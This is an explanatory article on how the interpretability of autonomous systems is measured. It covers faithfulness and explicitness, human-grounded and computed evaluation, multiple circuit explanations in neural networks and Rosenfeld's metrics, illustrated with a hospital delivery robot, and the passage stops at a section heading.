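# Measuring the Interpretability of Autonomous Systems from Inside and from Outside

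## What is being measured when a system is called interpretable

An autonomous system is a machine or program, such as a self-driving car, hospital robot or software agent, that chooses its own actions towards a goal without step-by-step human direction. It is interpretable to the extent that people can understand its decisions and anticipate its behaviour. Some researchers measure this from inside, by grading an account of the system's decision process. Others measure it from outside, by observing how well people predict, check, correct or work with the system, without assessing its decision process.

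People want interpretability largely because testing has limits. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) attribute this to what they call incompleteness. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, or every kind of discrimination a lender should avoid, so people ask for the system's reasons and check those instead. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanation when mistakes have minor consequences or when long use has shown that a system works, as with machines that sort mail by postal code.

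A robot carrying medicine through a hospital stops halfway down an empty corridor and stays there. The nurse waiting for the delivery wants to know why it stopped and whether it will happen again. The engineer who maintains the robot wants to know too, but in more detail and for different reasons. Someone measuring how interpretable the robot is could examine its software, the message on its screen, what the nurse now believes about it, or how soon the medicine arrives.

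### The procedure, the account of it and the understanding

Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, pull some of these apart with three letters. L is the agent's learned decision procedure. Developers produce it by training on many records, each of which gives values for a set of features along with the right answer, or target. For the hospital robot a record might hold the distance to the nearest object, the brightness of the light coming back from the floor and the robot's speed, with "stop" or "go" as the target. I, the interpretation, is a function that takes L and its data and returns a representation of L's logic, such as a list of rules, a heat map laid over the camera image or a sentence. E is the understanding of L that a person reaches by way of I. In symbols,

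E = I(L(R × F, T)),

where R stands for the records, F for the features and T for the target. Nobody could calculate anything with this equation. It fixes an order of dependence, from data to procedure to representation to understanding, and it has no term for the person, even though Rosenfeld and Richardson expect two users to end up with different values of E from the same I. The nurse and the engineer can read one line on the robot's screen and learn quite different amounts from it.

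Rosenfeld and Richardson reserve the word "explanation" for E. In ordinary usage, the word means the representation itself, such as what appears on a screen. Doshi-Velez and Kim also use it this way when they describe experiments that present people with an explanation. The ordinary usage suits measurement better, because researchers can show the same representation to many people and need a separate name for it, while E can be called "understanding". An explanation can be local, covering one decision (why the robot stopped this afternoon), or global, covering the whole procedure (when the robot stops in general).

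Suppose the engineer finds that low sun was glaring off the polished floor, and the trained network responded to the glare as it would to an obstacle. A screen message that read "Person ahead" would be easy to understand but false. A printout of the network's several million numerical weights would omit nothing, but no one could follow it. Rosenfeld and Richardson would say the message lacks faithfulness, which is the degree to which the logic in the explanation resembles the logic of L. (Other authors call it fidelity.) The printout lacks what they call explicitness, the degree to which the intended reader can readily understand the explanation.

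An explanation that is both faithful and explicit is transparent. Rosenfeld and Richardson require the logic in such an explanation to be practically identical to L's. A robot that ran on ten readable rules would meet this standard, since the rules would be both the procedure and the account of it, but even a good description of a neural network would not if a separate tool composed it. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions, stops being explicit when it grows to hundreds of branches. A large neural network is a black-box model, meaning that nobody can follow its decision process by reading it. According to *ISO IEC DTS 6254*, a draft specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, a structure of millions of parameters does not usually count as an intelligible representation of a decision process, even for someone with full access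 to it.

Other messages are not meant to be faithful. "Stopping keeps patients safe" gives the nurse a reason to accept the stop but no information about what caused it. Rosenfeld and Richardson call this a justification. It may be true and even useful, but it could accompany any stop, including one caused by a broken sensor.

Explicitness depends on the reader. People come to a robot with a mental model of how it behaves and why. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) holds that a good explanation has to be relevant to that model as well as to the question. If the nurse believes that the robot follows a line painted on the floor, a note about glare will mean very little until someone corrects that belief.

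### The same words with other meanings

Much of the literature uses these terms differently. In a specification on the subject, ISO/IEC (2025) concede "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and choose "explainability" as the umbrella term for whatever enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2021) would relabel Rosenfeld and Richardson's scheme. Their "explainability" would become "understandability", and their "interpretability" would become "explainability".

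The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws the line differently in *AI RMF 1.0*, its framework for managing AI risk. There, explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability concerns the meaning of its output given the system's purpose. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) illustrates the difference with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. For the hospital robot, the explanation is the glare and the interpretation is "your delivery will be late, send a porter". Under this definition, a perfectly faithful account of the sensor readings could leave the robot uninterpretable to the nurse, who has a patient waiting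 and can't use the readings.

Some roboticists apply the term to a robot's actions even when the robot sends no message. For Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, an agent's actions may be uninterpretable when they don't match what an observer expects, given the observer's picture of the agent. Researchers have built several formal measures of this match. A porter who has seen the robot stop at every patch of sunlight finds today's stop interpretable in this sense. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) concludes that behaviour which fits the user's expectations should need no further explanation. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, warn that merging this vocabulary with that of machine learning could cause confusion, because interpretability in machine learning generally means that an expert can gain insight into the mechanism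 by inspecting it.

"Interpretability" is already used in different senses, and the confusion matters for measurement because each sense leads the evaluator to examine something different. Someone who follows Rosenfeld and Richardson will compare the explanation with L, whereas someone who follows Chakraborti and colleagues will compare the robot's behaviour with the porter's expectations and may never open the software. It is least confusing to use "interpretability" for the general quality and name its two sides separately. Internal explainability is how far one can represent the system's actual decision process accurately and in a form that people understand. An external performance attribute is any observable outcome that serves as evidence of interpretability, such as the accuracy of the porter's predictions or the number of faulty stops that staff catch.

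### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

A hospital could report at least four different measurements for its robot. The robot's own task score could be the share of deliveries that arrive on time. The quality of the explanation is how faithful and explicit the screen message is, whether or not anyone reads it. The nurse's understanding can be measured with a prediction test, for example by showing the nurse a photograph of a sunlit corridor and asking what the robot will do there. The joint performance of staff and robot could be the time it takes for medicine to reach the patient, including delays from stops that somebody has to notice and clear.

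These numbers can change independently. A nurse may understand the glare problem but have no way to restart the robot, so the medicine is still late. A porter who knows nothing about glare may have found that a gentle push gets the robot moving, which improves joint performance without improving understanding. If the manufacturer fixes the glare problem in the same week that it adds a new explanation screen, deliveries will speed up, and people may wrongly attribute the improvement to the screen.

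Rosenfeld and Richardson recommend scoring L, I and E separately before combining them into a single weighted utility. The score for E is the weak part. They describe E as the user's acceptance of the interpretation, propose to quantify it through the user's performance, and count trust among its possible goals. These are at least three different things, and none of them is understanding. For example, a nurse who reads "Person ahead" and nods has fully accepted the explanation but now believes something false.

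Self-report measures, in which people rate their own understanding, confidence, trust or satisfaction, have the same difficulty. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studies agents whose software works with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its questionnaire has separate items for whether the explanation is satisfying, whether the respondent trusts the system, and "I understand how the autonomous system made this decision". Separating the items is good practice, but the nurse who believed "Person ahead" would still sincerely agree with the last one.

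### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in 2017 that researchers were evaluating interpretability on the principle that you'll know it when you see it. Some researchers assumed that a system useful in an application must be somehow interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as short rule lists, and then competed to build the most accurate model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim granted that both approaches have face validity, meaning they look reasonable to the people concerned. But neither approach gives a way to compare a model that relies on a few features with one that relies on a few typical examples, or to tell whether all short rule lists are equally interpretable. They proposed three kinds of evaluation to replace intuition.

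Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task, or a shortened version of it. Ward staff would work alongside the robot, some with explanations and some without, and the researcher would count the faults they caught or the time they lost. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a baseline, which is how much an explanation from another person helps. In the hospital, that explanation would come from a colleague who knows how the robot behaves. This kind of study directly tests whether the explanation serves its purpose, but it is slow and expensive because it takes up the time of people with other work to do.

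Human-grounded evaluation keeps human subjects but simplifies the task so that lay people can take part. Volunteers might watch short clips of the robot at home. In the simplest design, they see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they receive an explanation and an input and must predict the system's output, whether or not that output is right. A volunteer who expects the robot to stop at a patch of sunlight scores a point, even though the robot should have driven on. Counterfactual simulation also gives volunteers the output and asks what would have to change to get a different one. A good answer here would be "lower the blind". The two simulation tasks test prediction, while picking the better explanation tests preference, and volunteers could easily prefer "Person ahead".

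Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants. The researcher computes a proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as the number of rules or the depth of a decision tree. This takes little effort, and anyone can repeat it. But a rule count is evidence about understanding only if somebody has shown that people follow shorter lists of rules better, so Doshi-Velez and Kim think the approach is most appropriate once human experiments have validated the type of model being evaluated. They also allow it for methods that are still immature and where experiments on people would be unethical.

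They ask that the type of evaluation match the claim. A team that has shortened its robot's rule list can report that the list is shorter, but it needs an experiment with people before it can report that nurses understand the robot better. They leave as an open problem how results of one kind carry over to another. They imagine a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in each cell. Researchers might use it to discover which features of a method matter for which sort of task. They admit that filling it would take a lot of work, because each cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

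### What any measure needs

Whichever kind of evaluation a researcher picks, the resulting number has to meet the same demands as a number in psychology or medicine. It needs a scale, so that a reader knows what a 3 means and how it differs from a 4. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes such a scale for a draft engineering standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. An assessor scores a system from 0 to 5 separately for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses, checking at each level whether the system demonstrably has a stated property. This kind of scale puts systems in order but does not establish that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, so an average across the five groups would mean little.

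A measure also needs to be reliable, meaning that repeating it gives similar results. If one engineer grades a heat map 2 and another grades the same map 5, the grade depends mostly on the engineer. A nurse's rating of a robot is also unreliable if it varies widely from day to day when the robot hasn't changed.

A reliable measure can still capture the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is named after. The friendly false message could consistently earn high satisfaction ratings from every nurse, and a researcher who labelled those ratings "understanding" would be reliably measuring something else. Prediction tests are less exposed to this problem, though not immune, since the porter who has watched the robot for a month may predict it well without having read any explanation.

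Last, where possible, a measure should have ground truth, an independently known correct answer to check against. Prediction tests provide this with almost no extra work, because we can observe whether the robot stops at the sunlit patch. Faithfulness is much harder to grade, because one must know what process really produced the stop, and nobody can observe that process directly in a black-box model.

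One substitute, which Rosenfeld and Richardson take from work by Mohseni and Ragan, is to have people mark the regions of an image or the words of a text that they think account for the answer, and then score explanation methods by how well they agree with those marks. This gives a definite score that other laboratories can reproduce. But people looking at a picture of the corridor would probably mark the trolley by the wall, and hardly anyone would mark the shine on the floor. A heat map that correctly highlighted the shine would therefore score lower than one that wrongly highlighted the trolley. The marks record how a person would have reasoned, which is useful for judging whether an explanation will seem sensible to its readers. They measure faithfulness only to the extent that the robot reasons as people do.

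## Why internal explainability has no agreed scale

An engineer who wants to grade the hospital robot's heat map without relying on people's guesses has to compare it with the process that produced the stop. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know every weight in a neural network, can calculate its output for any input and can alter any internal value while it runs. Biologists don't have that kind of access to a brain. But the calculation consists of numbers, not concepts such as glare or obstacles. To grade the heat map, the engineer also needs a description of the stop in terms people use that is already known to be right, and nobody has one.

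### Faithfulness without an answer key

Because internal explainability has no agreed scale, researchers usually test behaviour instead. They change the input, run the network again and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the explanation. But one explanation can support several expectations.

Two tests of faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently. Suppose a robot stops when it detects both a shiny floor and a weak echo, or both a voice and a slipping wheel. It detects all four and stops. One explanation names the shine and the echo, and another names the shine and the voice. If an engineer gives the robot only the shine and the echo, it still stops, but with only the shine and the voice it drives on, so the first explanation looks more faithful. If the engineer instead removes the named features and leaves the rest, the second explanation looks more faithful.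 The robot still stops without the shine and the echo, because the voice and the slipping wheel remain, but it drives on without the shine and the voice, because neither pair is complete.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of three published criteria can reverse each other like this. Sufficiency tests the model with only the named features, and comprehensiveness tests it with those features removed. The third, infidelity, applies to explanations that give every feature a number, and measures how badly those numbers predict the change in the model's output when the features change. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". Everybody agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model, but a list of features doesn't settle whether those features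 were enough for the decision or whether the decision depended on them.

Faithfulness metrics often disagree in practice. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two of them to explanations written as sentences, using a set of commonsense questions called ECQA. Averaged over four language models, the metrics disagreed on whether an explanation passed in about 48% of cases, which is about as often as two coin tosses differ.

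Ayonrinde and Jaburi think faithfulness can be better defined. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, in which the explanation and the network produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, in which the explanation also matches the network step by step. For the latter, they compare the explanation with the network's "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the internal structures it has learned. The closer the explanation's intermediate values for each layer are to the network's own, the more faithful it is.

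This gives faithfulness something definite to measure, and it rules out explanations that only fit the outputs. But the engineer can't yet score "the robot reacted to glare", because she can't use it to predict intermediate values until someone decides which internal values represent glare. Matching is also not enough, since a full copy of the network would match perfectly without explaining anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that their programme rests on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms in networks that have learned to generalise.

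### Understandable to whom

People differ in what they can understand and what they want to understand. Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, sort them by their goals. Engineers want to build or change a system, users want to get something done with it, and "affectees" don't interact with it directly but are affected by what it does. When a driverless taxi brakes hard because of a reflection, these might be the developer, the passenger and the cyclist behind.

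The cyclist, the passenger and the developer each need different information. The cyclist needs to know which changes in the taxi's surroundings would have changed its behaviour, but not how the taxi calculated what to do. Zhou and Danks give the example of a system that computes x² − y². It might square both numbers and subtract, or multiply their sum by their difference, and someone who only supplies x and y has no reason to care which. The passenger needs to know what the taxi is designed to do and in which conditions it does so reliably. Only the developer needs to know the causal process inside the taxi.

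A developer might rate the message "Detector output 0.62 for class pedestrian, braking threshold 0.60" nine out of ten for explicitness, while a passenger might rate it one. The average, five, is far from both ratings. Zhou and Danks conclude that intelligibility is not an intrinsic property of a system.

A scale is still possible if each grade applies to an explanation for a particular reader. An assessor can report grades that way, much as IEEE P7001 does with its five groups, but would have to specify more than the reader's job. Rosenfeld and Richardson note that an expert checking legal compliance may study an explanation at length, while an ordinary user wants something short and can suffer from too much detail.

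Experts may also be unreliable graders of explanations. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Han and colleagues in which laypeople based their trust on how accurately an explanation represented the model, while domain experts based theirs on how well it matched what they already knew. A panel of such experts could agree closely with one another and still be grading explanations on familiarity rather than accuracy.

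Zhou and Danks also accept that a false statement can make a system more intelligible, which is an awkward consequence of their view. "The taxi brakes for anything in its lane" is untrue if the taxi ignores blowing leaves, but a passenger who believes it will make few mistakes and will remember it more easily than the full rule. The sentence would score higher than the full rule on explicitness but lower on faithfulness, so anyone who wants to give it a single grade has to decide how to weigh the two.

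### Several accounts of one network

Even if an assessor fixes the reader and the criterion, more than one explanation may get full marks. Much of the evidence for this comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reconstruct the algorithms inside trained networks. Researchers in this field often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for some behaviour, and then try to work out what each piece does.

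Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network and found 85 that made no errors. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR, accepting only labels that fitted the neurons' recorded activity. Each circuit allowed about 536 complete sets of labels on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might run. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 placements altogether, and every placement passed a test in which they altered internal values and compared the results.

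Larger networks had more competing explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so networks that perform many tasks may have fewer alternative explanations. However, these toy networks are very different from language models.

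Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same thing in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. Each scored 100% on its own, on a lenient test that a circuit passes if it ranks the right name above the wrong one. With either circuit removed, the rest of the network scored about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, although most of the other circuit was still in place. The two are evidently not simple backups for each other. Chen and colleagues regard each circuit as one valid account among many, and still as causally relevant.

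Separate sets of neurons that can produce the same change may be less common when a model is sure of its answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small language models questions that take two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and overwrote their values with those from the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model came to prefer the halfway answer, Simba in this example. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce the change. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident and in 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test.

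The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe the systems' general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how much such a description depends on the settings used to find a circuit. Mahale ran circuit searches on GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all from published tools, and used a fixed rule to turn the resulting circuits into statements of the required kind. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a statement, two picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the network's early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. Some of the disagreement was only about the size of the circuit. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits. This difference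 shows that the circuits carry some information, but the study covered only one model and one task.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces such results to two causes. Sometimes there is too little evidence to choose between explanations, and a stricter limit on which explanations count will help. At other times the network contains several pathways, each able to produce the behavior by itself. If the robot has two identical glare detectors and either can trigger the brakes, "detector A did it" and "detector B did it" are equally short and accurate, so preferring the simpler explanation doesn't settle which to choose. The engineer can find that the right account is "A or B" by switching the detectors off one at a time and then together.

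The paper's proposal is to declare three things in advance: the questions an explanation must answer, the forms it may take and the way to count errors. The score of an explanation e is then its expected error,

L(e) = E[D(q(C), S(q))],

where q is a question drawn from the declared set, q(C) is the network's true answer, S(q) is the answer that e gives, and D is the distance between them. Once somebody has fixed these choices, which explanation scores best is a matter of fact. If several tie, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them.

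A scale can be valid even if several accounts tie on it, but ties limit what a high score means. Thousands of accounts of the XOR network scored perfectly, so a perfect score could not show that any of them was *the* mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's ur-explanation is nevertheless unique. Uniqueness would help most in ruling out accounts that match only the outputs. It would help less with the rival sets of labels, because those already had to fit the activity of the neurons.

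### Good explanations of every part

Many autonomous systems now consist of several components, often built around language models, that perceive, plan, use tools and pass results to one another over many steps. Grading each component does not necessarily give a grade for the whole system, because the components can each be intelligible while their effects on one another are not. Zhou and Danks made this point about subsystems, and Zhu and colleagues later developed it for these "agentic" systems.

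They describe a perception error at step t that causes no immediate failure but limits the system's reasoning at t+2, affects its choice of tool at t+4 and produces a failed action at t+7. For instance, an office agent might misread a smudged figure on a scanned invoice, plan a payment in the wrong currency, pick the foreign-transfer tool and have the bank reject the transfer. A faithful explanation of the tool choice is that the plan called for a foreign transfer, and every other step has an equally good explanation. The accounts clerk can read all of these explanations and still not know that the trouble began with the misread figure.

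The explanations also come in different units. A heat map marks pixels, a language model's attention weights mark words, and a log lists actions. Nobody knows how to convert pixels into actions, so the average of a 0.9 score for the heat map and a 0.7 score for the log has no clear meaning. When a system serves many people at once, their requests overlap, and it can be hard to tell which explanations relate to the failure.

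Shapley values, a method from game theory that underlies the explanation tool SHAP, are a poor way to divide blame among a system's components. The method credits each component with the average difference that adding it makes, over all the orders in which the components could join. Zhu and colleagues object that most combinations of components make no sense here, because a planner with no perception has nothing to plan with. Even if one counts every incomplete combination as a failure, the values do not identify the component at fault. With four indispensable components, only the last to join makes a difference, and each comes last equally often, so each receives exactly a quarter of the credit, whichever one misread the invoice.

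Zhu and colleagues offer an argument but no experiment, and they are slightly too pessimistic about the problem. If the office can replay the run, an engineer can correct the misread figure, restart from that step and see whether the payment goes through. Zhu and colleagues also recommend building test systems with deliberate faults, so that the true cause of a failure would be known. However, both methods examine the whole run, and neither calculates a grade for the system from grades for its parts.

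### An attempt at one number

Rosenfeld and Richardson's weighted utility is arithmetic of this kind. An assessor lists the goals for the system, the explanation and the user, gives each an importance (Imp) and a grade, and multiplies everything together:

Utility = (Imp₁ × Grade₁) × (Imp₂ × Grade₂) × … × (Impₙ × Gradeₙ),

where Imp₁ + Imp₂ + … + Impₙ = 1.

Grades run from 0 to 1. Users, designers or an outside body such as a government decide how important each goal is. Rosenfeld and Richardson multiply the grades because some goals are hard constraints. If the law requires fairness and a system is unfair, its fairness grade is zero, which makes its utility zero regardless of its other grades.

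The importances don't do their job, though. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the formula is equal to

Utility = (Imp₁ × … × Impₙ) × (Grade₁ × … × Gradeₙ).

The first bracket contains no information about the system. If a hospital judges two robots on the same goals with the same importances, that bracket is the same for both and cannot affect which robot ranks higher.

Say robot A gets 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.5 for explicitness, and robot B gets 0.6 and 0.8. The grades multiply to 0.45 for A and 0.48 for B, so B wins. A hospital that cared about almost nothing but faithfulness would still have to buy B. The usual repair is to use the importances as exponents, so that each goal contributes Grade^Imp:

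| Importance of faithfulness / explicitness | Original formula: A | Original formula: B | With exponents: A | With exponents: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.072 | 0.077 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.113 | 0.120 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.072 | 0.077 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

With the importances as exponents, the hospital that puts 0.8 on faithfulness gets robot A. A grade of zero is still a veto, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. A weighted average would also take the importances into account, but it would let a high grade elsewhere make up for breaking the law.

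The original formula also gives a flawless system a lower score when it has more goals. If the goals are equally important, the system scores 0.25 with two goals and 0.00032 with five, so scores can't be compared between hospitals that listed different numbers of goals. The version with exponents gives 1 in both cases.

All of this is easy to fix, but the grades are a harder problem. Rosenfeld and Richardson acknowledge that no accepted measure exists for the elements of I, the explanation. They ask whether grades for explicitness or faithfulness should run from 0 to 1 at all and, if so, on what basis. A small change in one grade can change which robot wins, even if the robots' order on each goal stays the same. Suppose a second laboratory agrees that robot B is more explicit than robot A but marks A at 0.6 instead of 0.5. The products are now 0.54 for A and 0.48 for B, so A wins. Multiplying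 grades makes sense only if 0.8 is twice as explicit as 0.4, and nobody has shown that for any scale of explicitness. Rosenfeld and Richardson also list transparency as a goal alongside faithfulness and explicitness, although they define it as the combination of those two, so the formula would count the same qualities twice.

They wrote this in 2019, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) still lists the lack of accepted metrics for faithfulness, completeness and usefulness among the main problems of mechanistic interpretability. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers in that field do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". *Position* (2026) calls the evaluation of explanations fragmented.

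### Managing without a scale

Internal explainability can still be real despite these difficulties. People could tell hot water from cold long before anyone agreed on degrees. Similarly, the robot either responded to the glare or it didn't, and "Person ahead" was false even if nobody could say how false. Someone who believes that a network runs one true algorithm can accept every difficulty above and keep looking for it, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that they will need evidence that singles it out.

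For some purposes, a yes-or-no test of an explanation is enough. American lenders who refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and under the official interpretation of the rules, those reasons may relate only to factors the lender actually scored. A notice that cites the applicant's length of employment fails if the model never received that information. Shanklin and colleagues, who use these notices as their case study, show the limits of this test. Lenders must also rank the factors to identify the principal reasons, and the official interpretation offers two ways to do so. They may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed, or below the average of everyone who applied. The two methods can produce different reasons, so the rules exclude many explanations but don't determine which of the rest to give.

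Another pass-or-fail check is to run a method on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so a method fails if it finds a learned mechanism there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social judgement in a dead fish. The paper applies two common methods to BERT, a language model, with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews, and both find apparent traces of whether a review was positive. A standard statistical correction would remove these false correlations, but the paper cites harder cases. Passing the check doesn't show that a method is good, because a method that correctly finds nothing in a random network may still be wrong about a trained one.

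Mahale also turns stability into a yes-or-no rule. A circuit-based statement is fit to file only if a large enough share of defensible analyses reach it, and the most lenient version of the rule sets that share at 80%. The most common statement about GPT-2 small failed because 41% of the analyses reached it. The rule can be applied without knowing which statement is true.

Rosenfeld and Richardson suggest yes-or-no grades as a fallback. These turn their formula into a checklist, because the product is zero if the system fails any item and the same constant if it passes them all. A checklist would be enough to reject a robot that displays "Person ahead" in an empty corridor, but it would not help a hospital choose between two robots that had both passed.

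## Scores computed from an explanation

A hospital choosing between two robots that both pass its checklist could ask its nurses which robot's explanations they prefer. *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rosenfeld, 2021) warns against relying on such studies. Many explanations of black-box models come from a separate tool that writes them after the decision. People may like such an explanation, and even do better work with it, although it has little to do with how the system decides. Researchers who set out to show that their explanation helps will then take the result as confirmation.

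Rosenfeld borrows a dilemma from computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. If the explanation follows a different logic from the model, it is unclear what a user study of the explanation evaluates. If it follows the same logic, developers could run the explanation itself and discard the black-box model. This second point doesn't hold for local explanations, because an accurate explanation of why a robot stopped once can't control the robot for the rest of the day. Rosenfeld also cites a study of 3,800 people in which more detailed explanations hurt performance. He instead proposes four scores that a computer can calculate without human subjects.

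### Rosenfeld's four metrics

Rosenfeld imagines a company whose agent looks for cancer in medical images. The agent is 99.5% accurate, compared with 97% for radiologists. It gives no explanations, and the company has noticed that doctors often trust it when they shouldn't.

His first metric, D, is the gap in performance between the black-box model and the best known transparent model for the task. If the transparent model is 95.5% accurate, D is 0.04, or 400 extra mistakes in every 10,000 scans. The black box is then justified if the company would give up less than 0.04 in accuracy for a model that people can read. If a transparent model built from a few carefully constructed features reaches 99%, D falls to 0.005, and the black box becomes much harder to justify.

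R is the number of rules in the explanation. Rosenfeld turns it into a penalty:

penalty = λ × (number of rules − c), or zero if there are c rules or fewer.

Here c is the number of rules allowed without penalty, normally one, and λ is the penalty for each further rule. With λ = 0.005 and five rules, the total penalty is 0.005 × (5 − 1) = 0.02. The company subtracts the penalty from the model's accuracy, so a five-rule model that is 95.5% accurate scores 0.935.

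The choice of λ can determine which model scores higher. Suppose a nine-rule model is 97% accurate. At λ = 0.005 it scores 0.930, which is lower than the five-rule model's score. At λ = 0.002 it scores 0.954, which is higher than the five-rule model's 0.947. At λ = 0.005, a decision tree with a thousand rules would incur a penalty of almost 5, which makes no sense because accuracy can't exceed 1. Rosenfeld suggests user studies as one way to set λ and c, which would bring human subjects back into the measurement.

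F is the number of input features used in the explanation, and it is penalized in the same way. Rosenfeld suggests not penalizing the first seven or so features, based on the psychologist George Miller's estimate of how many items people can handle at once. A constructed feature counts as one if the user understands it as well as a raw feature, so an edge in an image counts once, however many pixels it contains. This is sensible, but it lets an analyst lower F by combining features.

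Both R and F assume that people understand shorter explanations better. Goel and Weber (2025) make a similar assumption in *Measuring Interpretability*, where they validate computed measures against two notions they consider generally accepted: that deep learning is less interpretable than decision trees, and that interpretability falls as the number of features rises. F would pass the second check automatically because it is the number of features. In at least one experiment, however, a formula's complexity did not predict how accurately people worked with it.

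S is the stability of the explanation. The company draws slightly different samples of its data, generates an explanation from each and measures how much the explanations overlap. One such measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both explanations divided by the number in at least one. If two explanations each list five features and share four of them, the similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. The penalty is λ × (1 − similarity), so it is zero when the explanations are identical.

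### Equal accuracy, different logic

Rosenfeld claims that when D is zero, the two models are equivalent and the company should use the transparent one. The advice is good, but two models can have a D of zero without being equivalent. Two classifiers that are each 99.5% accurate make 50 mistakes each in 10,000 scans. On a yes/no task, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If their mistakes fall on different scans, they disagree on 100 scans, or 1% of the total, even though D is zero.

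Those 100 scans could be the ones that matter. Rosenfeld himself worries about an agent that misses cancer in only one ethnic minority. The black box could make all its mistakes in that group while the transparent model's mistakes were spread evenly, and an auditor who read the transparent model's rules would find nothing wrong. Even two models that give the same answer for every scan may rely on different features. One might respond to tumours and the other to a mark that the scanner in the cancer ward leaves on its images.

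A large gap is more informative than a small one. A model that is 99.5% accurate and one that is 95.5% accurate must disagree on at least 4% of cases, and on a yes/no task they can't disagree on more than 5%. So D can be used to prove that two models differ, but not that they are the same. Counting the cases where their answers differ would be a better test of sameness. Rosenfeld knew of an earlier "disagreement" metric but preferred the performance gap, which makes different types of explanation easier to compare.

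Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, argue that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They add up the effects that the explanation assigns to the features and measure how closely the totals match the model's outputs on new data. A perfect match scores 1, and always guessing the model's average output scores 0. On 13 real datasets, explanations from SHAP scored 0.80 on average, and those from LIME, which fits a simple model around each case, scored 0.54.

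Their results also show that an accuracy gap can be misleading. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1, the black boxes averaged 0.917 at the original task and the predictors rebuilt from SHAP averaged 0.895. A simple statistical model that Selbæk and Hammer fitted directly to the data, without using the black boxes, reached 0.900. Judged by D, this model is a slightly better stand-in for the black boxes than the predictors built from explanations of them.

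The rebuilding test adds up separate effects, so it can't represent a robot that stops only when a shiny floor and a weak echo occur together. A low score may therefore mean either that the explanation is bad or that the model depends on combinations of features. The ranking of methods also depends on the data. SHAP scored 0.096 higher than partial dependence plots, which show the model's average output at each value of a feature, on the real datasets, but slightly lower on artificial data with unrelated features.

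### Taking away the important parts
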